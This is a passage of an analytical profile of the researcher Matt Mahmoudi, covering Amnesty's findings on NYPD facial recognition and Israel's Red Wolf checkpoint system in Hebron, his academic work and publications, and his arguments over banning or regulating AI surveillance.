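JURIST's *Rights groups claim 2,700 NYPD documents disclosed in lawsuit reveal 'surveillance abuses'* includes no police response to these findings. The NYPD states its general position in its published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). The department added a reference to "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology" in November 2023 and revised the policy in February 2026 to comply with a new city law on surveillance. The improvement may well be real, since records from 2020 cannot show how good the software is now, but it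 has no bearing on the two men who were not dancing.

### New York's proposed bans

San Francisco and Boston have banned facial recognition, at least for their own agencies, but New York has not. When Amnesty published the police records, a majority of the city council had sponsored two bills against facial recognition, but neither had become law.

On 5 November 2026, S.T.O.P. welcomed Mayor Zohran Mamdani's endorsement of Intro 0213, a bill by the council member Shahana Hanif. It would ban facial recognition and other biometric surveillance in sports arenas, grocery shops and other places open to the public. Mamdani was responding to the scanning of visitors' faces by the owner of Madison Square Garden. The bill was still before the council. Because it is aimed at businesses, it would leave police use of facial recognition, which Ban the Scan originally set out to stop, largely unaffected.

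### Red Wolf at the Hebron checkpoints

In New York, Amnesty had to infer what the police might do with the cameras, but in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, soldiers and residents described facial recognition being used to decide whether people can walk home. A 1997 agreement left part of the city, known as H2, under Israeli military control. About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live there. Palestinians must pass through checkpoints to reach work, school and hospital, while settlers use other roads.

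Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes three connected tools. Wolf Pack is a military database of West Bank Palestinians, with their photographs, addresses, relatives and permits. Blue Wolf is a phone app that lets a soldier photograph a face and see what the database holds on that person. Red Wolf does the same job at checkpoints. From the testimonies, it works roughly like this:

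1. A person enters the checkpoint and has to stop in front of the cameras. One commander counted about ten of them.
2. The software compares the face with those in its database, which contains only Palestinians. This is a one-to-many search, so the person does not have to show a document.
3. The result appears on a soldier's computer. Green means that the person may pass. In a video that accompanied the report, Mahmoudi described a yellow light for an unknown face and a red one that people dread.
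4. The soldier lets the person go on to the exit turnstile, or holds them for questioning or arrest.
5. If the software does not know the face, it stores the new photograph without the person's consent. The soldier can then attach an identity number to it. After enough visits, the software recognises the person without help.

Soldiers therefore train the software as they work. One recalled a competition in his battalion to enter the most new names. Blue Wolf had a similar contest, which ranked units by the number of faces they photographed, with prizes for the winners.

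It is less certain what happens to people the software does not recognise. Amnesty International's press release *Israel/OPT* (2023) states that they "will be denied passage", while the report states that they "may" be. The report's wording fits the evidence better, since the commander described matching unknown faces to identity cards as an ordinary part of the job.

In the video, Mahmoudi also went further than the report. He said that once Red Wolf has stored a face, "any checkpoint" in the Palestinian territories or Israel will recognize it. Amnesty investigated Red Wolf only in Hebron. The report describes Red Wolf's link with larger databases as a fact in one passage and as a "high likelihood" in another, inferred from the similar information the tools display.

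### The evidence from soldiers and residents

The account of how Red Wolf works relies mainly on a commander who had served in Hebron. Two other soldiers, unconnected to him, corroborated it. All three had spoken to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans that collects testimony about service in the occupied territories and opposes the way the army controls Palestinians there. In May and June 2022, Amnesty's researchers also interviewed 21 people, seven of them in Hebron. Two residents of H2 said that soldiers had identified them at the checkpoint before they showed any papers. Five people suspected that facial recognition determined who could pass.

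In East Jerusalem, where the Israeli police run a camera network called Mabat 2000, the researchers walked through an area of ten square kilometres with a 360-degree camera to record surveillance equipment. The Digital Verification Corps, the student network that Mahmoudi had helped to run at Cambridge, authenticated 39 videos. Fifteen showed Israeli forces detaining Palestinians and apparently using surveillance technology. The researchers did not do a similar survey in Hebron because of fears for their safety.

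Nobody from Amnesty examined Red Wolf's software. "We could not interrogate the software up close for access reasons or security reasons," one of the team told Kawash (2023), in *The system learns to recognize you*. There is therefore no error rate, and no count of how many people the system has turned back. Still, it seems well established that the army scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints, because Amnesty is not the only source. The UN's humanitarian office had reported facial recognition at six Hebron checkpoints by 2019, and the Washington Post described face-scanning cameras there in 2021. The details of how Red Wolf stores and shares the results are less well established.

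### The army, the camera makers and the word apartheid

Amnesty decided from the start not to approach Israeli officials during the research, because it feared leaks and risks to its staff. It wrote to the government on 19 April 2023, 13 days before publication, and had received no answer by then. The army later told the New York Times that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations" and tries hard to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily lives. Its answer on facial recognition neither confirmed nor denied that Red Wolf exists. It said it could not discuss "operational and intelligence capabilities", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

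Amnesty could not establish who made the software. In East Jerusalem it found cameras sold by the Chinese company Hikvision and the Dutch company TKH Security, and suspected that the cameras might be connected to Mabat 2000. Hikvision did not reply. Amnesty's report includes two replies from TKH's chief executive, although The Times of Israel reported that neither company had commented. He said that TKH had done no business with its Israeli distributor since August 2019, had no access to the cameras and had no direct relationship with the Israeli security forces. He did not answer Amnesty's questions about indirect links or about how TKH checks for human rights risks.

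Mahmoudi was less careful about this in *Automated Apartheid*, an interview with Democracy Now!, where he spoke of the companies whose cameras "are plugging into the Mabat 2000 system" as though Amnesty had confirmed the connection.

The report's title relies on an earlier Amnesty report, which concluded in February 2022 that Israel's treatment of Palestinians met the legal definition of apartheid, an institutionalised regime in which one racial group systematically oppresses and dominates another. Mahmoudi's team took that conclusion as given and argued that facial recognition strengthens such a regime by making restrictions on movement easier to enforce and protest more dangerous. Israel denies that it practises apartheid and says it needs the technology to keep its citizens safe. There had been attacks in Hebron, including a wave of stabbings in 2015, after which the army closed most of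 H2 to Palestinians who did not live there. Amnesty accepts that some of the policies may have had legitimate security aims, but considers the way Israel carried them out grossly disproportionate and discriminatory.

The Israeli newspaper Haaretz agreed with Amnesty and wrote of "biometric apartheid" in an editorial. In a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast, the Cambridge professor Saul Dubow saw "compelling and very disturbing parallels" with South Africa but thought the differences were important too. South Africa's government had hoped to hold all useful information about Black people in one central bureau, but never managed it with paper records. Dubow said digital technology gives Israel far more control.

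Red Wolf's database is good evidence of unequal treatment, because it holds only Palestinians' faces and Israelis do not have to pass the cameras. It is weaker evidence of the reason for that treatment. The Hebron activist Issa Amro told the New York Times that the cameras seemed not to be used to identify Israelis who attack Palestinians. If he is right, security cannot be the whole explanation, or at least not security for everyone. Someone could accept all of this and still reject the word apartheid, which depends on a much larger argument about Israeli law and intentions.

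### A ban or better rules

Mahmoudi's objection to facial recognition rests on consent and, as in his book, does not depend on the technology making mistakes. He told Democracy Now! that the owner of a phone has agreed to the face check and the image stays on the phone, while one-to-many searches need a large database of people who mostly never agreed to be in it. He regards such systems as "by design, technologies of mass surveillance", and greater accuracy would not change that. His best example is Hebron, where a Red Wolf system that never made mistakes would leave fewer people stuck at the turnstile but tighten the army's control over where Palestinians can go.

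Amnesty makes the same argument under human rights law, which requires an intrusion on privacy to have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and to be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Amnesty holds that collecting biometric data in bulk from people not suspected of wrongdoing can never be proportionate. It also argues that people will stay away from protests if they expect the police to identify them.

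This argument is convincing about a camera that scans everyone who walks past. It is less obviously right about a detective who compares one picture of a robber with photographs of people the police have already arrested. Those photographs would still reflect whom the police chose to arrest, but the search would not examine every passer-by. Amnesty wants to ban both practices, though a law could forbid the first and allow the second for serious crimes, with a judge's permission.

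Police forces generally defend their searches by saying that a match is only a lead, which officers have to confirm before they arrest anyone, but this does not protect people if officers do not follow it up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) describes two wrongful arrests. Police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although they already had video showing that the suspect was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. That is a small number next to New York's 22,000 cases, but it includes only arrests in which somebody found out that the software was involved.

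New York's experience also weakens the case for regulating facial recognition instead of banning it. A city law, the POST Act, required the police to disclose their surveillance tools, and the department had its own policy on facial recognition. The Legal Aid Society (2025) accused the police of evading both in a protest case by having the fire department use facial recognition for them. It sued the fire department for the records and called for a state ban on law enforcement's use of the technology.

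A ban that covered only the police would have had the same gap. This is one reason Amnesty demands a much broader ban, which would stop companies from developing, selling or exporting the technology for identification and stop every public agency from using it. Amnesty International (2026) repeated in a submission to a UN expert that the technology is "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". A broader ban closes the loopholes, but it is harder to pass and, if the searches solve serious crimes, would leave more of them unsolved. The figure of 22,000 cases does not include outcomes, so it does not help to estimate how many. That number could decide the matter for someone who wants regulation, but Mahmoudi's argument, taken strictly, does not depend on it.

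## Cambridge posts, teaching, publications and public statements

Mahmoudi kept teaching at Cambridge while he worked for Amnesty. In September 2023 he was an affiliated lecturer in sociology, according to a guest biography from MIT Sloan Management Review (2023). By 10 September 2024 he was also an assistant professor in digital humanities, according to the University of Copenhagen's *DALOSS is excited to welcome Dr. Matt Mahmoudi as an affiliate researcher* (2024). He probably took up the second post between those dates, but it could have been slightly earlier. The 2023 biography may have been out of date, because it still gave 2023 as the publication year of a book that came out in 2025.

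Cambridge Digital Humanities also lists him as an assistant professor for a talk on 26 February 2025. Mahmoudi's Bluesky profile, which appears above his November 2025 announcement of the New York police records, mentions both the Cambridge post and his work for Amnesty Tech.

### Teaching and "Whose City?"

His university profiles list the book as forthcoming, so they date from before February 2025. He was then teaching "Control & Resistance in Digital Societies", a module of the sociology paper SOC3, and also taught MPhil and PhD students at Cambridge Digital Humanities. He supervised a few undergraduate dissertations in sociology too. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Matthew Mahmoudi, CDH* lists his interests for graduate projects as critical race theory, urban studies, migration studies and the social study of science and technology, especially where they deal with AI and surveillance.

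His research project is called "Whose City? Red-lining & Resistance in Digital Cities". Redlining was the practice by which American lenders refused mortgages in certain neighbourhoods, many of them Black, that maps had marked in red. Mahmoudi extends the word to digital systems. On his University of Cambridge sociology profile he describes a cycle:

1. A technology company tries out a system on a marginalised group, which serves as its test population.
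2. The trial helps the company win a large contract with a city.
3. The city pays for the system and makes the company's access to residents' data legitimate.
4. The company sells the data to police and immigration authorities, uses it to develop further products, or does both.

The last step contains two claims that need different evidence. Companies commonly use data to improve their products and often say so, but sales to the police would have to show up in contracts or other records. The project has an advantage over his thesis because it covers marginalised city residents in general, not only migrants. If companies use poor white districts as test sites just as often, poverty would explain the pattern at least as well as race.

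### Copenhagen and Foxglove

In September 2024 Mahmoudi became an affiliate researcher of DALOSS, a University of Copenhagen project on how digital societies lose data. The university's *Data loss (DALOSS)* divides the subject into disappearance, as when links stop working; destruction, as when an office has to decide which records to erase; and dispossession, which the researchers study among communities on social media. Nanna Bonde Thylstrup, who leads the project, won a European Research Council grant for it while at Copenhagen Business School, according to the school's *New research will tell us more about what losing data means*. The school's *Data loss* lists the grant as running from April 2023 to March 2028.

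Mahmoudi's interest there is in Denmark's "ghetto laws", which impose special measures on housing areas that the government selects partly by their share of residents from "non-Western" backgrounds. He wants to know how AI in policing and public services changes the city for those residents. This fits only loosely with a project about losing data, since the systems he has in mind collect it. But Denmark is a good place to test his ideas because the category is written into its law, while in New York he had to infer racial sorting from where the cameras and kiosks stood. He would still have to show that the software uses the category.

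He also sits on the advisory council of Foxglove, a British non-profit that takes governments and technology companies to court. Foxglove's undated biography of him, *Matt Mahmoudi, Advisory Council*, lists both his Cambridge and Amnesty posts. In 2020 Foxglove helped challenge an algorithm that the Home Office used to sort visa applications, partly by nationality. The Home Office withdrew the algorithm before the case was heard.

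### The colonial history of policing

Mahmoudi and five other scholars set out the historical argument behind much of this work in *Colonial Lives of the Carceral Archipelago* (Axster, Danewid and colleagues, 2021). They argue that state violence is older than it appears in research that explains mass imprisonment and harsh policing by neoliberalism, the turn towards free markets and smaller welfare states since about 1980. According to that research, governments cut social support and then relied more on police and prisons to control the people who lost it. The six scholars find this explanation compelling but incomplete.

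They borrow the term "carceral archipelago" from the philosopher Michel Foucault to describe a connected set of places and practices that includes prisons, police, detention centres, segregated cities and reservations. They argue that researchers tend to treat policing as each country's domestic business, which hides its colonial origins. In their view, policing at home and colonial war abroad have been linked from the start, with methods passing between them. They also argue that border control and criminal justice grew out of a common effort to restrict the movement of colonised people and the poor. Finally, they trace electronic monitoring and other surveillance technology to the same history, which is the part of the argument closest to Mahmoudi's own research.

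The article is written as a conversation, with the speaker's name before each passage. The conversation began at a workshop in Sofia in 2019 and continued online in the spring and early summer of 2020, as protests over the police killing of George Floyd spread. The authors wanted to support those protests. They think returning to the welfare state of the decades before neoliberalism would not be enough, and they call for abolishing both the carceral archipelago and racial capitalism.

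The history is a good reason to doubt that those decades were a golden age, but it is less helpful in explaining when imprisonment rose. The American imprisonment rate more than quadrupled between the early 1970s and the late 2000s, and a colonial past that was the same in both periods cannot explain the rise by itself. The scholars the article criticises do offer an explanation. The two accounts are compatible, since governments may have had a new reason to use old methods more. But then the case for abolition needs more than the history, because someone could accept every link to the colonies and still think a police force can be reformed.

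Mahmoudi returned to the subject of borders in *Resisting Borders & Technologies of Violence* (2024), a collection he edited for Haymarket Books with Mizue Aizeki and Coline Schupfer. Aizeki had worked at the Immigrant Defense Project, one of the two groups whose list of deportation raids he mapped for his thesis. As the title suggests, the editors regard digital border tools as instruments of violence that people should resist, and they see little scope for improving them.

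### Profiling and "Made in Palestine"

Two works that his Cambridge profiles list as unpublished have since appeared. One is his chapter "Made in Palestine: Repackaging Apartheid as 'Smart' Cities" in *Suppressing Dissent* (Hassan and Hellyer, 2024), a book about restrictions on speech and activism concerning Palestine and Israel, published on 7 November 2024. The chapter combines his two main subjects, smart cities and the surveillance of Palestinians. It appears in a part on ways of repressing speech and activism, between a chapter on Israeli restrictions in the West Bank and one on online censorship.

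The other is an article that he wrote with Graham Denyer Willis, his former doctoral supervisor. They submitted it to *Security Dialogue* as "From Passport to Proactive Profiling", and the journal published it in volume 56 as *From 'ID' to proactive profiling*. The article distinguishes fingerprint checks, which tie a person to a body to establish who they are, from digital identity, which it defines as what a state or its contractors can piece together from data held by private companies. Border agencies use digital identity to guess what people intend to do, especially people still abroad whom they suspect of planning to cross the border and do harm. The article uses two very different cases to examine this practice and argues that it most heavily affects vulnerable groups such as refugees and missing people.

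The distinction is useful because the two methods fail differently. If a fingerprint scanner misidentifies someone, they can give another print. But someone whom an official suspects of a harmful intention has nothing comparable to offer, and if the official refuses them entry, nobody will find out whether the suspicion was right. In practice, the two methods are often used together. At the Hebron checkpoints that Mahmoudi investigated for Amnesty, the face scan identified a person, and a soldier could draw further conclusions from the relatives and permits listed in the database behind it.

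### Where AI does harm

Mahmoudi has written as a guest author for Just Security, a website on law and national security. He set out his views on AI at greater length in a 2023 podcast interview, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Protecting Society From AI Harms*. He was interviewed with Damini Satija, who ran Amnesty Tech's work on algorithms in welfare and other public services. The hosts were Sam Ransbotham, a professor of analytics, and Shervin Khodabandeh, a senior partner at the consultancy BCG. Most of their guests explain how they use AI profitably. The hosts pressed him and Satija on whether better technology could solve the problems they described.

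Mahmoudi attributes the harm to the software, staff and institution together. He said that a system's effects in the world are what matter, and that the code itself is "somewhat irrelevant". He took an example from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who has studied software that scores the risk to children. If a family has attracted many reports, the social worker sees a red signal. Mahmoudi thought that replacing the signal with a written description would not help much. He did not explain why, but one reason is that the reports depend on whom neighbours and officials choose to watch.

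He therefore rejects the idea that removing bias from software is good in itself. Satija was more willing to accept that technical fixes exist, but she argued that an unbiased tool could still serve a discriminatory policy. She described software in San Francisco that was meant to help social workers talk to people about their housing needs, but the social workers used its scores to decide who got help.

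Khodabandeh replied that designers could add safeguards that make it almost impossible to use a tool in that way. His point is reasonable, at least for San Francisco, where the problem arose because the tool was used differently from how it was designed to be used. Foxglove's visa case also counts against the claim that code hardly matters, because the objectionable rule was in the software and a lawyer who ignored the code would have missed it. Mahmoudi's position is easier to defend if he means only that clean code is not enough.

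Ransbotham raised a harder objection. His mother had been a social worker in foster care, a field he described as understaffed and overworked, and he still found it appealing to give such workers an imperfect tool that was better than what they had. Mahmoudi answered, without giving figures, that in one programme Eubanks studied, the state spent more on propping up a failed system than hiring more social workers would have cost. The claim fits some cases well, such as Indiana's attempt to automate welfare, which Eubanks also describes. That attempt ended with the state cancelling a contract with IBM worth more than $1 billion. But the claim does not show that a busy social worker does more harm with a cheap tool than without one. Human judgments about families can be biased too, so the fair comparison is between decisions made with and without the tool.

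Mahmoudi likes to assign students Chellis Glendinning's "Notes Toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto". He takes from it the principle that all technologies are political, which in practice means asking which policy a system serves and whether the money spent on it would do more good elsewhere.

### What to forbid, and who decides

Mahmoudi believes nobody should consider deploying an AI system before testing its possible effects on society and human rights. He applied the same thinking to chatbots, which he said "appear to be in perpetual beta". He argued that their makers can always blame faults on too little data or an unfinished model. Since people already use these products, he wanted them regulated immediately, however large the models were or still needed to become.

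Chatbots have improved enormously since 2023, and his remark about a "prescribed fantasy of efficiency" is much less convincing now. The case for regulation still holds because it rests on the products' effects, and a chatbot that works well will have more of them. Chatbots are harder to test in advance than housing algorithms. A housing algorithm does one task, so a city can compare its decisions with those of its staff before adopting it. People use a chatbot for almost anything and its maker keeps changing it, so a test before release will miss a good deal. Regulators would also have to monitor chatbots after release and be able to order changes.

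Mahmoudi called the European Union's AI Act "a really good first attempt". Satija, who was working on it, was more critical in the second part of *Protecting Society From AI Harms*. She said the drafters had promised a law that would keep up with new technology, but then did not know how to fit generative AI into it. She wanted rules about outcomes, such as discrimination, that would apply to any technology. The final 2024 Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with additional duties for the most powerful ones.

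Mahmoudi thinks some uses would be unacceptable whatever the test results. Khodabandeh asked whether he would accept tools like facial recognition if they stopped making mistakes in ten or twenty years. "That's terrifying," he answered. Besides his usual objection that accuracy makes an unjust institution more effective, he feared that people might have no way to challenge a government that had lost their support. He expected the police to carry out a "digital stop and frisk" of everyone without people knowing.

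But precision might also reduce such stops, because officers who can find a particular suspect have less reason to search everyone who fits a vague description. Whether it does depends on what the police want and who can restrain them. Mahmoudi points out that most of New York's street stops did not lead to an arrest, which is some reason to doubt that officers were only looking for particular suspects. His worry about a government that has lost public support is harder to answer, because such a government could also ignore the rules meant to restrain it.

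Ransbotham, who once worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggested that AI might need global rules, as nuclear technology does. Mahmoudi agreed that states should accept binding obligations, including in warfare, but said that local campaigns had achieved the most so far because residents are good at pressuring their own council members. He cited Portland, Oregon's legislation on facial recognition and a New York proposal to ban the technology in housing. He hoped such laws would spread and build demand for global ones. Satija added that policymakers and large companies decide which problems AI should solve, while the Black and Brown communities that often bear the harm have little say.

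Giving those communities more say might not produce the bans Mahmoudi wants. Eric Adams, who as mayor proposed expanding facial recognition in New York, won his party's nomination in 2021 after campaigning on crime, with strong support in Black working-class neighbourhoods. Within five years, the city's voters had elected his successor, Zohran Mamdani, who has endorsed a ban on the technology in businesses open to the public.
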